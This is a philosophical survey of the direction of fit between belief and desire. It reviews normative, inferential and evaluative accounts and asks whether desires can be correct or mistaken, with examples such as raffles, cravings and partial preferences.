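Some philosophers hold that norms are part of what beliefs and desires are. In *Direction of fit and normative functionalism*, Zangwill (1998) holds that "folk psychology is normative", where folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they think and want. In his view, belief and desire each have a "rational essence".

Zangwill defines beliefs and desires by their connections with other mental states, as Sobel and Copp report. A state with the content that *p* is a belief only if the perceptual experience that *p* would make the state rational. It is a desire only if it would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. Seeing a loaf in the cupboard makes it rational for Ruth to believe that there is bread there, but not to want there to be. Wanting bread there makes it rational for her to intend to get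 some, but believing that there is bread there does not. Zangwill objects to starting instead from the idea that one should believe that *p* only if *p* is true but may properly want *p* when it is false, because he would then have to explain how truth differs from satisfaction.

Sobel and Copp reply that Zangwill inherits Smith's problem with perceptions. He needs an experience that is not a belief but bears on the rationality of beliefs just as a belief would, and they doubt that any such state exists. This objection seems weaker against Zangwill than against Smith. A driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to believe that the road is wet. But the appearance quite plausibly still gives her *some* reason to believe it, even though her knowledge of hot roads outweighs that reason. Beliefs about things that nobody perceives are a bigger problem for him. People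 believe that 17 is a prime number, for example, but no perceptual experience has that content.

The second objection is that Zangwill has the explanation backwards. Sobel and Copp hold that a state is subject to certain norms because it is a belief, so the norms cannot be what makes it one. They draw a comparison with murder, which differs morally from other killings but must also differ in some non-moral way that explains the moral difference. Likewise, if beliefs should track the world and desires need not, that must be because beliefs can or do track the world in a way that desires do not.

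Not all norms depend on a prior difference of this kind. A chess piece is a bishop because the rules allow it to move only diagonally. Its shape does not explain the rule, since people can use a bottle top as a bishop. But the bottle top has to obey the rule only because the players have agreed to treat it as a bishop, and their agreement is an ordinary fact about what they do. Nobody makes such an agreement about beliefs, so a defender of Zangwill would have to explain what else makes norms apply to them.

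Gregory also defends a normative account and argues that it avoids two of Sobel and Copp's objections. On his account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, while desires are states that give us reason to change the world. More exactly, to be a desire that *p* is to be a state that, if *p* is false, gives the person a *subjective reason* to make *p* true. His later paper *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* treats the two directions of fit as roles that a single state may play towards different propositions.

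Philosophers usually call a reason subjective if it depends on how things look to the person. If Ruth believes her train leaves at six, but the railway has cancelled it without her knowledge, she still has a subjective reason to hurry to the station. The word "subjective" makes Gregory's account easier to accept, because he can say that a desire to murder out of curiosity counts in favour of murder from the desirer's point of view, without saying that there is anything to be said for murder. He also speaks only of *a* reason, which can be slight and which other reasons can outweigh, so a person may have a reason to do something that he firmly intends not to do. His account therefore fits disowned desires better than Humberstone's does. But a man who finds his murderous desire merely repulsive may deny that it gives him even a slight reason, and it is not clear that he is wrong.

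The definition also has an advantage over Smith's and Zangwill's, because its condition is simply that *p* is false, with no mention of perception. On the usual meaning of "subjective", however, this creates a new difficulty. Suppose Ruth wants there to be bread in the cupboard. Her flatmate has eaten the last of it, but Ruth still thinks there is plenty, so as things look to her, she has no reason to go to the shop. Changing the condition to *Ruth's believing* that there is no bread gives the right result, but the definition of desire then relies on a prior understanding of belief.

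In a 2025 conference talk, *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Paar applies this account to the theory of value. A *fitting-attitude* theory defines value in terms of the attitudes that it is fitting to have. For example, it might define a good picnic as one that is fitting to desire. Some philosophers who hold such theories explain "fitting" in terms of reasons, so that for something to be good is for there to be reasons to desire it. Paar argues that a normative account of direction of fit suits these theories particularly well and significantly improves them. The attraction is that, if a desire is itself a state that gives reasons, the theorist can explain both goodness and the desire that goes with it in terms of reasons.

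This combination needs two different kinds of reason. Ruth has reasons for wanting a picnic, such as that her friends will enjoy it, and wanting a picnic gives her a subjective reason to arrange one. A foolish desire may give someone a subjective reason to act even though there was no reason to have the desire. Gregory's definition concerns what a desire does once a person has it, so a fitting-attitude theorist cannot use the definition alone to say when a desire is fitting.

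### Testing the norms on ordinary verbs

Linguists also use direction of fit. In English people believe *that it will rain* but want *it to rain*, and many other languages also use different constructions after the two verbs. In 2024 Moltmann suggested that the choice of construction might depend on direction of fit, which she defined by norms. On her definition, an attitude has the belief-like direction if it is correct exactly when it is true. A speech act such as a request has the other direction if an action performed in recognition of it is correct exactly when the action does what was requested.

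Grano notes that Moltmann restricted the second half of the definition to speech acts because hopes and desires do not quite fit it. If John wants it to be sunny tomorrow, there is no action for his desire to make correct or incorrect. Moltmann still counts desires as telic, but for a different reason. People normally respond with pleasure when a desire comes true, and they cannot have that response unless the world is as they wanted. The norm thus applies to requests but not to desires, just as Anscombe's "mistake" applied to orders and intentions.

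Grano tests Moltmann's proposal on a range of English verbs. "Ann's belief was correct" means that her belief was true, but "Ann's desire was correct" sounds odd and does not mean that she got what she wanted. In a second test, which is his own, "Ann has good reason to believe that she will be a doctor" can mean that she probably will be, but "Ann has good reason to want to be a doctor" cannot. Hope fails the first test but passes the second, since "Ann has good reason to hope that she will be a doctor" can mean that her chances are good. Grano concludes that hope has both directions, which is also the view of *A State of Besire*. Fear gives similar results on the two tests, but nobody says that a fear was "fulfilled", and he suggests that fear may have only the belief-like direction.

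The first test is whether people call an attitude "correct" simply to mean that its content is true. Desires clearly fail this test. But people might also call a desire correct or incorrect in another sense, for instance because its object is or isn't worth wanting, and a test for truth would not detect this.

### Are the two directions forms of one relation?

For Frost, all these repairs are wasted effort, because the two directions of fit have too little in common to be directions of the same thing. The usual slogans suggest a single relation that runs either way:

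Thetic: Ought-to-fit (mind, world)

Telic: Ought-to-fit (world, mind)

If this were right, it would explain why there are exactly two directions, because two things can be ordered in only two ways. But the explanation works only if the relation is exactly the same in both directions. If an account says that beliefs ought to fit the world and that the world, *with some qualifications*, ought to fit desires, it describes two different relations. Platts added a qualification of this kind when he wrote "crudely".

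Frost first asks what sort of "ought" could appear on both lines. It cannot be a moral one, because there is no moral sense in which the world ought to fit a desire to murder. It cannot be about what helps people survive either, since false beliefs sometimes do that and fulfilled desires sometimes do not. If the "ought" comes from reasons or from rationality, we first need to know how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, and once we know that, we do not need a theory of direction of fit. This last objection also applies to Gregory, but only if he meant to explain the difference between the two kinds of reason. He can reply that he takes reasons for granted and uses them to explain belief and desire.

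The best remaining candidate is a bare standard of correctness, like the one a score sets for a pianist. Such a standard need not determine what anyone should do. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that someone might have good reason to play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata incorrectly, for example to amuse a friend. Frost accepts that such standards are norms in a thin sense, but argues that they still work differently for the two directions of fit.

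The standard of truth applies to every belief, but no comparable standard applies to every intention. Anscombe imagined a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. Whatever he does, he never begins to buy shark tackle, so there is no purchase to be correct or incorrect. The argument is more convincing for intentions than for desires, because if the man merely *wants* to own shark tackle, we can say that his desire is unsatisfied without looking for a purchase to criticise.

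Another difference is that people believe *that* something is so but intend *to do* something. Philosophers can remove this difference by treating intentions as attitudes to propositions, but the propositions would still have to be about the person's own actions, and beliefs have no such limit. If philosophers lift the limit, telic attitudes can have any content, including that 2 + 2 = 4, and the theory no longer explains what such attitudes have to do with action.

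In Frost's example, a man can no longer get into last year's jeans and complains that they *ought* to fit him. His complaint is merely petulant, because the jeans are not faulty, having been designed for a different waist, and they cannot notice the problem and stretch. It makes sense to demand that a belief fit the world, because the believer can look at the evidence and change her mind. When the demand is that the world fit the mind, only the person who acts can respond to it. We therefore assess her action, which is not something outside the mind and opposite to it. This also explains why it sounded strange to blame the world for a wet Saturday when Ruth wanted a dry one, since the weather had no obligation to be as she wanted.

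On Frost's reading, Anscombe never thought that there were two symmetrical directions. She compared beliefs with a type of event, an action that goes right if the person does what she has in mind to do. Frost calls these "telic events". A belief can be false, and an action can go wrong in its own way, as in Anscombe's example of saying to herself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Humberstone thought that a false belief lies behind every mistake in performance, but a person who knows which button is which can still press the wrong one through clumsiness. Desires have no place in this comparison, since a desire can go unfulfilled without any mistake, as it did for the man who settled for margarine.

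A defender might give up the symmetry. Gregory's account is already asymmetrical, since it treats beliefs as states we have reason to change and desires as states that give us reason to change something else. *A State of Besire* mentions a more asymmetrical possibility, on which beliefs *ought* to aim at truth while desires *do* in fact aim at their own fulfilment, but adds that this asymmetry may be a problem for all talk of directions of fit. An asymmetrical account could still describe a real difference between belief and desire, but it would not entitle us to infer facts about desire by reversing facts about belief.

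Timothy Williamson's changes of mind show how hard it is to find the right mirror image of belief. Miracchi and Carter explain in *Refitting the Mirrors* that in 2000 he paired knowledge with action and belief with desire. By 2017 he had replaced desire with intention, arguing that practical reasoning ends in an intention rather than another desire. He then moved desire to the side of belief, holding that to desire that *p* is to believe that *p* is good. On this view, the world should fit the desire as regards *p*, but the desire should fit the world as regards whether *p* is good.

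Miracchi and Carter think he should have given up the mirror analogy. They hold that many attitudes and purposeful activities are subject to norms in both directions of fit. They also hold that knowledge stands to belief as action stands to intention, because knowledge and action are achievements, while belief and intention are attempts. Desire has no obvious place in that scheme, since wanting something is not yet attempting it.

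### Two kinds of reasoning

Two other proposals base the contrast on how people reason. Tenenbaum (2006), in *Direction of fit and motivational cognitivism*, starts with the step from how things first strike someone to what she concludes. A stick half under water looks bent, but she concludes that it is straight. A second slice of cake looks worth having, but she concludes that she had better not. The ideal of truth guides the first conclusion, and the ideal of goodness guides the second. On this version of direction of fit, according to *A State of Besire*, a belief is defective if it does not respond properly to the evidence, and a desire is defective if it does not guide the person to the good.

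Tenenbaum finds no way to draw the distinction without circularity, so he doubts that it can provide the definitions of belief and desire that philosophers wanted from it, though he thinks it does clarify how practical and theoretical inquiry differ. He also denies that Anscombe's shopping list illustrates the distinction. He takes her example to be about two mistakes in inference. The shopper has to go from something general, "butter", to a particular packet, and he picks the wrong one. Practical mistakes always lie in a step from the general to the particular, while theoretical mistakes lie in steps that end in something general. If so, the example does not bear directly on what makes a desire good or bad, because the shopper makes his mistake after he has settled what to buy.

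Archer argues in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* that the usual account confuses an attitude's direction of fit with its aim. Belief aims at truth, so a person should revise a false belief. Assumptions made for the sake of argument and fantasies about being someone else also represent things as being a certain way, but nobody has to give them up because they are false. If direction of fit depended on what needs revising, these attitudes would not share belief's direction of fit.

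Archer therefore proposes a test based on inference. Someone who believes that the office door is shut, and that if it is shut the professor is away, can infer that the professor is away. Someone who merely wants the door to be shut cannot infer this, although the desire and the belief have the same content. A desire works like the command "Shut the door!", which can be in force while the door is open. Fantasies support inference as beliefs do. A fan pretending to be Harry Potter at a convention can reason that he is Harry Potter, that if he is Harry Potter then Voldemort killed his parents, and so that Voldemort killed his parents. The inference is valid although he believes neither the first premise nor the conclusion.

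Grano asks whether this test is precise enough to classify particular verbs. Sentences about pretending and dreaming fail both Moltmann's test for the belief-like direction and the one Grano added, but grammatically they behave like sentences about believing, so Archer's view would be a welcome explanation. But the word "pretend" does not appear in the Harry Potter inference. The inference shows what follows from certain sentences when someone utters them in a game, but it is less clear what it shows about the attitude of pretending.

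The test also depends on the difference between truth and satisfaction. Archer allows that there may be inferences between commands. From "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce!", one can apparently infer "Fight for freedom!". Carrying out the first two commands guarantees carrying out the third, just as the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion in an ordinary valid argument. To say why ordinary inferences belong with belief and inferences between commands belong with desire, Archer has to say that the former preserve truth and the latter only satisfaction. Zangwill thought a theory of direction of fit should explain this distinction.

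Even so, assuming and fantasising show that the supposed link between direction of fit and mistakes does not hold. A poor man who daydreams that he is rich has an attitude with the same direction of fit as belief, and its content is false, but he has not made a mistake. On Archer's account, a false belief is mistaken because belief aims at truth, and an attitude's direction of fit does not determine what it aims at.

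## Does it follow that desires cannot be mistaken?

People who conclude from direction of fit that desires cannot be mistaken seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. A desire that *p* is not at fault merely because *p* is false.
2. The truth of *p* is the only thing that a desire that *p* could be accurate about.
3. So desires are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Ruth's desire for bread, for example, is not mistaken merely because the cupboard is empty. If it could be mistaken only about whether there is bread, it is not mistaken at all.

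The argument needs a small repair, because an attitude can be inaccurate without being at fault. The poor man's daydream of being rich is an example. As Archer explains in *The Rational Significance of Desire* (2013), calling an attitude false describes its logical structure, while calling it incorrect evaluates it. Step 1 should therefore say that a desire that *p* is not *inaccurate* merely because *p* is false. This is just as plausible, since when Ruth wants bread, she does not thereby represent the cupboard as containing any. But even if desires are never inaccurate, they could be incorrect in some other way.

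### Wanting what one believes to be false

Step 1 seems right. In La Fontaine's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Lauria (2017) holds in *The "Guise of the Ought-to-Be"* that the fox goes wrong both in believing that the grapes are sour and in ceasing to want them just because he could not get them.

Yet *A Puzzle about Desire* derives something close to the opposite from four plausible principles about an ideally rational person. They concern what she wants wholeheartedly, after considering everything relevant:

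- Awareness: if she believes that *p*, she knows that she believes it.
- Epistemic Responsibility: for any *p* she considers, she wants it to be the case that she believes *p* only if *p* is true.
- Conative Consequence: if she wants it to be the case that if *p* then *q*, and she knows that *p*, then she wants *q*.
- Consistency: she does not want both *p* and not-*p*.

Suppose that Sarah, an ideally rational Yankees fan, believes that her team is losing and wants it not to be. By Epistemic Responsibility, she wants it to be the case that she believes the team is losing only if it is. By Awareness, she knows that she believes it. By Conative Consequence, she therefore wants the team to be losing, which Consistency forbids because she also wants it not to be. So Sarah cannot want her team not to be losing while she believes that it is. She must either talk herself out of the belief, which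 would be wishful thinking, or drop the desire as soon as she sees the score. If that were right, a rational person's desires would have to change to fit the facts as she sees them, much as her beliefs do, and step 1 would be in doubt.

Giving up Awareness helps little, because most fans know what they think the score is, and the argument still applies to them. Conative Consequence seems to have counterexamples. Suppose you want a friend to file for bankruptcy only if she cannot pay her bills, and you learn that she has filed. Surely you need not start wanting her to be unable to pay. The paper replies that you can give up the conditional desire instead, because the principle only forbids you to keep it, know that she has filed, and still not want her to be unable to pay. Treating the four principles as rules with exceptions does not help either, because exceptions should be unusual, and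 people often want things they believe to be false. A version of the puzzle returns even if we replace wholehearted desire with degrees of desire, because the standard definitions in decision theory assign no degree to a desire for something the person is certain is false.

The philosopher Christian Piller, who found the puzzle independently, blames it on Epistemic Responsibility. In his view, a rational person wants to believe a proposition if it is true and wants not to believe contradictory pairs, but she has no further desire to believe *only* what is true. *A Puzzle about Desire* objects that, on this view, a false belief is bad only because it involves ignorance or contradiction. Being wrong seems bad in its own right, just as losing a bet is worse than not betting.

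The paper favours a *contrastive* account of desire. To want *p* is to prefer the way things would be if *p* were true to the way they would be if it were false, and the context determines which possibilities count. When Sarah thinks about the game, she compares different scores and prefers those in which the Yankees are not losing. When she thinks about her own beliefs, she holds the score fixed and prefers not to be wrong about it. She does not want both results in any single context. The paper describes the account as unfinished. For example, it does not settle whether the relevant possibilities are those that matter to Sarah or to the person describing her.

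According to the paper, direction of fit cannot solve the puzzle. It explains why the conclusion is unacceptable, but none of the principles conflicts with it, and Epistemic Responsibility even seems to state belief's direction of fit. But Epistemic Responsibility uses an ordinary "only if", which Humberstone avoided for good reason, because what Sarah wants would also come about if the Yankees fell behind. If Sarah instead wants not to believe that the Yankees are losing, *given that* they are not, nothing follows about whether she wants them to lose. The contrastive account makes much the same change when it holds the score fixed. A careful statement of belief's direction of fit therefore blocks the argument, and step 1 stands.

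### What else a desire could be accurate about

Step 2 is the crucial step, and Platts's formula does not support it. He wrote only that the falsity of *p* is "not yet a failing in the desire", which leaves room for other failings. Whether a desire that *p* is correct might depend on something other than whether *p* is true, such as whether *p* is good. The desire would then be telic towards *p* and still be correct or incorrect.

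Archer gives the example of someone who wants to kick a puppy, although doing so would not be good. The person should give up the desire or leave it unsatisfied. Nobody would say that the world should change so that kicking puppies becomes good. Kicking the puppy would satisfy the desire without making it any less misguided.

The word "fit" makes such cases easy to overlook because it has two senses, which *Against representations with two directions of fit* distinguishes. In this debate, a state fits the world when its content matches the facts. Fear can also be said to fit danger, because danger makes fear appropriate. Allan Gibbard, for example, says that a plan to go left fits a situation in which there is a tiger on the right, even though the plan's content does not mention the tiger. The paper describes it as misleading to call this second relation a direction of fit, and that seems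 right. But it follows that a theory of direction of fit does not settle whether a desire can be appropriate or inappropriate to its object.

If we explain direction of fit in terms of fault, as Searle did, we can show that a desire that *p* is not a belief that *p*. Archer gives the example of a person who has no wine with dinner. If she believes that she is having wine, her belief should change, but if she wants wine, her desire can stay as it is. So her desire is not the belief that she is having wine. It could still be the belief that having wine would be *good*, because the lack of wine does not show that belief to be wrong either.

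Archer thinks that Smith's account, unlike the fault-based one, excludes the view that desires are beliefs about what is good. This conclusion seems hasty. Smith compares how a perception that not-*p* affects a belief that *p* and a desire that *p*. But someone can see that she has no wine and still believe that wine would be good. Evidence that wine would not be good should remove this belief, and such evidence often removes desires too, as it removed Hume's longing for the fruit.

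The other accounts also fail to show that desires cannot be mistaken. Humberstone says that a person who wants *p* intends to bring it about, but that person could also intend not to want *p* if *p* is bad. Zangwill says what a desire makes it rational to intend, and Gregory says what a desire gives a person reason to do. Neither definition rules out that something could count against having the desire.

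Archer's account comes closest to supporting the conclusion that desires are neither accurate nor inaccurate. On this account, a desire has command-like content, which is "doable" or "undoable" rather than true or false. A desire therefore cannot be a belief or a perception, even one about goodness. The account thus gives a direct reason to deny that desires are true or false, without relying on step 2. But Archer allows that attitudes with different kinds of content could be correct under the same conditions. For example, a desire for wine could be correct exactly when having wine would be good, without being true.

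### Can one state have both directions?

If a desire can be telic towards one thing and thetic towards another, it has both directions of fit. *Against representations with two directions of fit* argues that nothing can have both. Its main target is Searle's theory of *declarations*, utterances that make something true by representing it as true. When a priest pronounces a couple married, the words describe them as married and also make them so. Raimo Tuomela makes a similar claim about a group that accepts squirrel pelts as money.

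The argument's first premise is that direction of fit makes a difference only when the representation and the world disagree. Suppose "bananas" is on a list but there are none in the basket. A detective should cross out the word, and a shopper should fetch bananas. If the list had both directions of fit, both changes should happen, leaving bananas in the basket but not on the list. Both would then have to change again, and so on forever. On Smith's account, the two tendencies would cancel each other out.

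Someone might reply that declarations cannot fail, since a pronouncement that leaves the couple unmarried was never a declaration. The paper answers that direction of fit concerns what should happen *if* there were a mismatch. An infallible God would have no false beliefs, but if one of them were false, God should change the belief rather than the world.

The endless exchange depends on making both changes at once. If the shopper fetches the bananas first, the list and the basket agree and there is nothing left to correct. The paper's other point does not depend on timing. Each direction of fit makes one of the two repairs wrong, since nobody should correct a record by changing the shopping or carry out an order by rewriting it. If a list had both directions, each repair would therefore be both required and wrong. Though this is a conflict rather than an infinite series, it is still a good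 reason to doubt that one state could have both directions towards the same proposition.

The argument does not apply to states like Bromwich's besires, whose two directions of fit concern different propositions, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose that Ruth's desire for a picnic also represents the picnic as good. Correcting a mismatch in one direction then does not create a new one in the other. If the picnic would be good and she has not arranged it, she should arrange it and keep the desire. If it would not be good, she should give up the desire, and then nothing requires her to arrange a picnic.

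Gregory relies on this difference in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*. He defends the view that to desire to do something is to believe that you have a *normative reason* to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. On this view, if you have lost your scarf and want to buy another, your desire is the belief that you have a reason to do so. That belief should match the facts about your reasons, and your conduct should come to match what you want to do.

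Gregory argues that direction of fit is fundamentally a contrast between two roles rather than between belief and desire, because intentions and memories have a direction of fit too. Nothing prevents one state from playing both roles. We may call it a "desire" when we are interested in its power to motivate and a "belief about a reason" when we are interested in its sensitivity to evidence, just as we might have two names for a multi-purpose penknife. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* raises the difficulty that only an attitude's dominant direction determines its character. The comparison suggests a reply, since a penknife can have both a blade and a corkscrew without really being just one or the other.

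This defence shows that the view is consistent with direction of fit, and Gregory claims no more for it. It leaves open whether desires are beliefs of this kind. Gregory defended the view at length in *Desire as Belief* (2021). In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer argues against both this view and the version that takes desires to be beliefs about what is good.

### Lauria's objection to evaluative views

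Lauria accepts that desires can be correct or incorrect, but he denies that they are evaluations. His argument relies on a test for direction of fit. A belief is satisfied when its content obtains, which is also when the belief is correct. For desires, the two conditions differ. A virtuous but unlucky Juliet can have a correct desire that is never fulfilled, and a vicious but lucky Romeo can have an incorrect desire that is. Lauria concludes that a state has belief's direction of fit if its conditions of satisfaction and correctness are identical, and desire's direction otherwise. On this test, desires' having the opposite direction of fit to beliefs is no evidence that they lack a standard of correctness, and the examples of Juliet and Romeo assume that they have one.

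Lauria then applies the test to evaluations. A positive evaluation of a picnic is satisfied exactly when it is correct, which is when the picnic is good. Evaluations therefore have belief's direction of fit, so desires cannot be evaluations. One could reply that desire is a special evaluation with the opposite direction, but Lauria finds this ad hoc. If desire is essentially an evaluation, that should help explain its direction of fit.

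This is a good objection to the view that wanting a picnic is just judging it to be good. It is less effective if the desire has two roles, so that Ruth's desire is satisfied if the picnic takes place and correct if the picnic would be good. These conditions differ, so Lauria's test gives the desire the right direction. Lauria rejects this reply in a note, referring to his doctoral dissertation for the reasons.

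He also describes a version of the evaluative view on which goodness belongs to the *manner* in which a desire represents its object, much as remembering something represents it as past. The content of Ruth's desire is then just that there is a picnic. If satisfaction means that the content obtains, as it does for belief, this version passes the test too, but so does gladness. If a man is glad that Mary is on his side, the content of his gladness obtains when she is, but his gladness is correct only if this is also good. Gladness would then have the same direction of fit as desire, which is implausible because the man already takes it as a fact that Mary is on his side. Lauria avoids this result by saying that emotions are satisfied when their objects have the relevant value, but then "satisfied" means different things for emotions and desires.

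Lauria's own proposal is that to desire something is to represent it as what *ought to be*. If Sam ought to keep a promise and does not, Sam's conduct should change and the norm should stay as it is. On this view, the world should fit our desires because it should fit norms. The person who has the desire need not always act. If Romeo wants to see Juliet and meets her by chance in Venice before he can arrange it by letter, he gets what he wanted and has done nothing wrong. This proposal, too, leaves room for mistaken desires, since people can represent something as what ought to be when it ought not to be.

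### Does the error lie in an accompanying belief?

A follower of Hume can accept most of this and still hold that any error lies in an accompanying belief, not in the desire. Ruth wanted a picnic and believed it would be good. The belief was false, and on this view her desire merely accompanied or resulted from it. The same goes for the person who wants to kick a puppy, if he thinks it would be good.

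Lauria gives an argument that would help the Humean here, although he uses it to support a different theory of desire. He once wanted a paper plane, and the desire became easier to understand when he explained that he finds paper planes beautiful. If this evaluation causes the desire, the two must be separate, because nothing causes itself. But this does not rule out every view on which desires are evaluations. Finding paper planes beautiful could lead someone to judge that it would be good to have one, and his desire could be that judgment.

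Desires respond to evidence, but this does not settle the matter either, because Gregory and the Humean can both explain it. Gregory notes that someone who wants to vote Conservative may lose the desire when she learns that there are no good reasons to do so. He thinks her desire was a belief about reasons, while the Humean thinks she lost a belief on which her desire depended.

It is more useful to look for cases in which someone has the belief or the desire but not both. Gregory discusses Sally, a smoker who knows she has very good reasons to quit but goes on smoking. A Humean might say that she has the belief without the desire. Gregory thinks she does want to quit, which is why her situation is frustrating, but that the desire is failing to motivate her. He compares this with beer, which has the power to make people drunk but does not always do so.

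Suppose Sally wants another cigarette but sees nothing good about having one. She has no false belief about the cigarette, so the Humean finds no error. Gregory would have to say that she does believe she has some reason to smoke. Others think a desire is more like a perception, so the cigarette *seems* good to her even though she knows better. Likewise, a half-submerged stick looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and the appearance is inaccurate although her belief is correct. If desires are appearances of this kind, Sally's desire is also inaccurate, even though she has no false belief.

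To defend step 2, the Humean has to show that Sally's desire does not itself present the cigarette as good. Direction of fit does not show this. Everyone in the dispute agrees that Sally's desire is not mistaken merely because she has no cigarette.

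## What could make a desire correct or incorrect

If Sally's desire for a cigarette is mistaken, something other than her not having one must make it so. One old suggestion is that a desire is mistaken when its object is not good. Medieval philosophers held that people desire things only *under the guise of the good*, so that anyone who wants something must see some good in it. Lauria and Deonna trace this idea back at least to Plato. The idea is about what desiring involves, but it also suggests when a desire is correct. If wanting a cigarette involves seeing some good in having one, the desire is correct when having one would be good.

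### Goodness and the raffle

The philosopher Allan Hazlett states this standard in two parts, one for desires and one for preferences:

- A desire that *p* is correct if and only if it is good that *p*.
- A preference for *p* over *q* is correct if and only if it is better that *p* than that *q*.

Whether a desire that *p* is correct depends on how good *p* would be, not on whether *p* is already true. Someone who wants a rival to fall ill has an incorrect desire because the illness would be bad, whether or not the rival falls ill.

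Hazlett distinguishes correctness from obligation and from value. A true belief about the number of tiles on a roof is correct, but nobody is obliged to form it, and it is worth very little. Likewise, it would be good if a stranger in Lisbon found her lost keys, but nobody is obliged to want her to find them. An incorrect desire can also be worth having. Suppose a rich eccentric will pay for a hospital if Ruth comes to want a toothache. She would do well to acquire the desire, but it would still be incorrect because the toothache would be bad.

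On fitting-attitude theories, the good is whatever it is fitting to desire. If these theories are right, the first biconditional is true but useless as a test, because identifying what is good would require already knowing which desires are fitting. Hazlett's standard can explain why a desire is correct only if goodness does not depend on the correctness of desires.

Preferences raise a harder problem. Ruth and a stranger hold the last two tickets in a raffle for a bicycle, and each would get the same use and pleasure from it. Ruth wants to win, and this desire is correct, since it would be good if she won. But she also prefers her own win to the stranger's, and neither outcome is better than the other. Her preference is therefore incorrect, and so is the stranger's opposite preference. This problem of partiality extends far beyond raffles. People want their own children to get well, their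 own friends to find work and their own team to win, and they usually don't think the world would be better for it.

One could repair the standard by making it egoistic, so that a preference is correct when its object is better *for the person who has it*. Ruth's preference then counts as correct. But suppose her brother needs the bicycle to get to work, and she would rather he won it than win it herself. This preference is incorrect by the egoistic standard, although it seems admirable and involves no obvious mistake.

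Considering what is better for people in general does not help, because Ruth's gain and the stranger's then cancel out as before. One could instead require only that the outcome be better for at least one person. Ruth's and the stranger's preferences would then both be correct, but so would almost everybody else's. For example, a successful burglary is better for the burglar, so anyone who preferred that it succeed would have a correct preference.

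A subtler repair makes goodness relative to the person. It is better *relative to Ruth* that she wins, and better *relative to the stranger* that he does. An outcome can be better relative to someone without being better for them. It may be better relative to a father that his daughter takes the last place in the lifeboat, even though he will drown. This repair gives the right result in all these cases, but it is hard to say what "relative to" means. If it means only that the father thinks the outcome better, he can hardly ever be wrong, and if it means that he is correct to prefer the outcome, the standard for correct preferences is circular.

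Hazlett concludes that the original standard is right and that partial preferences are illusions. Ruth's winning looks better from her position, but it isn't. This is easier to accept for bicycles than for children. A mother who was indifferent between her own child's recovery and a stranger's would seem to have something wrong with her, not to have seen through an illusion. Hazlett's distinctions allow him to say that a mother ought to have the partial preference, or that it is good that she has it, even though it is incorrect. His position is consistent, but it implies that decent people are wrong about most of what they care about, whereas we rarely think that a decent person ought to have a false belief.

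### Desires as appearances of value

The talk of illusion fits a theory that Graham Oddie defends in the collection edited by Lauria and Deonna. For Oddie, to desire something is for it to appear good in some way, and to be averse to it is for it to appear bad. An appearance is not a judgment, so a cigarette can look good to Sally even though she knows it isn't. Lauria reports that defenders of this theory compare desire to seeing things from a particular place. How large a star looks depends on how far away the viewer is, and whether a night at the opera appears good may similarly depend on what a person cares about. Ruth's preference for her own win could then be like a nearby lamp looking bigger than a star.

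Oddie explains the theory with two characters. A demon has put a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him switch on any radio within reach. He dislikes the noise, gets no pleasure from the switching and would be just as happy if there were no radios. Oddie thinks Radioman does not want the radios on and has no reason to switch them on. Radiowoman behaves the same way, but because it seems good to her that a radio is on. She does want the radios on, and her behaviour makes sense given how things seem to her.

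Suppose the demon gave Radiowoman her desire too. The desire is then a systematic illusion of goodness. If she finds out where it came from, it gives her no more reason to think radios should be on than the Müller-Lyer illusion gives an informed person to think the lines are unequal. Oddie calls the desire defective even if she never finds out, provided that it isn't actually good for radios near her to be on.

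The theory explains what desires represent, but not when they are right, because Oddie leaves open what value is. If nothing has value, every desire is misleading. If facts about value depend entirely on what people desire, desires are much less open to error, although a single desire might still be wrong because it conflicts with the rest. Everyone can want something and be mistaken only if value is independent of desire. Oddie does think desires are evidence of value. If something seems good to a person, they have some reason to judge that it is good, just as they have some reason to judge that a wall is white if it looks white.

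Gregory objects that desires, unlike appearances, change when people hear what others say. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he recalls a trailer that made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but he did not much want to see the film because reviewers and friends had said it was terrible. The trailer for *The King's Speech* looked excruciatingly dull, but he made some sacrifices to see the film because he had heard it was superb. Someone could reply that the recommendations changed how good the films seemed to him. Gregory answers that it is then unclear how an appearance differs from a belief. His examples are persuasive for desires people form by asking around, but cravings like Sally's often persist whatever anyone tells her.

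### Reasons to act

If Gregory is right that desires are beliefs about normative reasons, a desire to do something is correct exactly when the person has a reason to do it. Suppose a woman wants to buy a scarf because she thinks she has lost hers, but it is at the bottom of her bag. If she has no other reason to buy one, her desire is incorrect. According to *Desire as Belief*, the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person thinks the reason is, so a desire can also be stronger or weaker than it should be.

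Partiality is less puzzling if reasons are the standard for whether a desire is correct. Ruth has a reason to hope she wins the bicycle because she would enjoy riding it, and the stranger has a matching reason to hope he wins. A father may have a reason to save his daughter that other people on the ship do not share. We would still need a theory of reasons to determine whether Ruth really has *more* reason to favour her own win, but this standard does not assume from the start that her preference is an illusion.

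The condition is also permissive, because any reason, however slight, is enough. If the pleasure of a cigarette gives Sally a small reason to smoke, her desire to smoke is correct, and she goes wrong only if she wants the cigarette more than that reason warrants.

Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. This is his answer to an apparent counterexample to his view, which is that people get hungry whatever they think about their reasons. People often want dessert when they are not hungry, and someone on a religious fast can be hungry without wanting food. He says the feeling is not a belief, but people usually take it as a reason to eat, and the desire to eat consists in taking it that way.

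Gregory deals with weakness of will by distinguishing desire from motivation, as he did in Sally's case. In another of his examples, Tabatha knows she should see a dentist but insists she doesn't want to. Yet she would naturally ring up and say she wants an appointment, so Gregory concludes that the pain is what she doesn't want. Addiction raises the reverse problem, as when Amy craves heroin but believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be motivating her far more than it should, that a primitive drive may be moving her instead of a desire, or that both may be happening while she also wants to avoid withdrawal.

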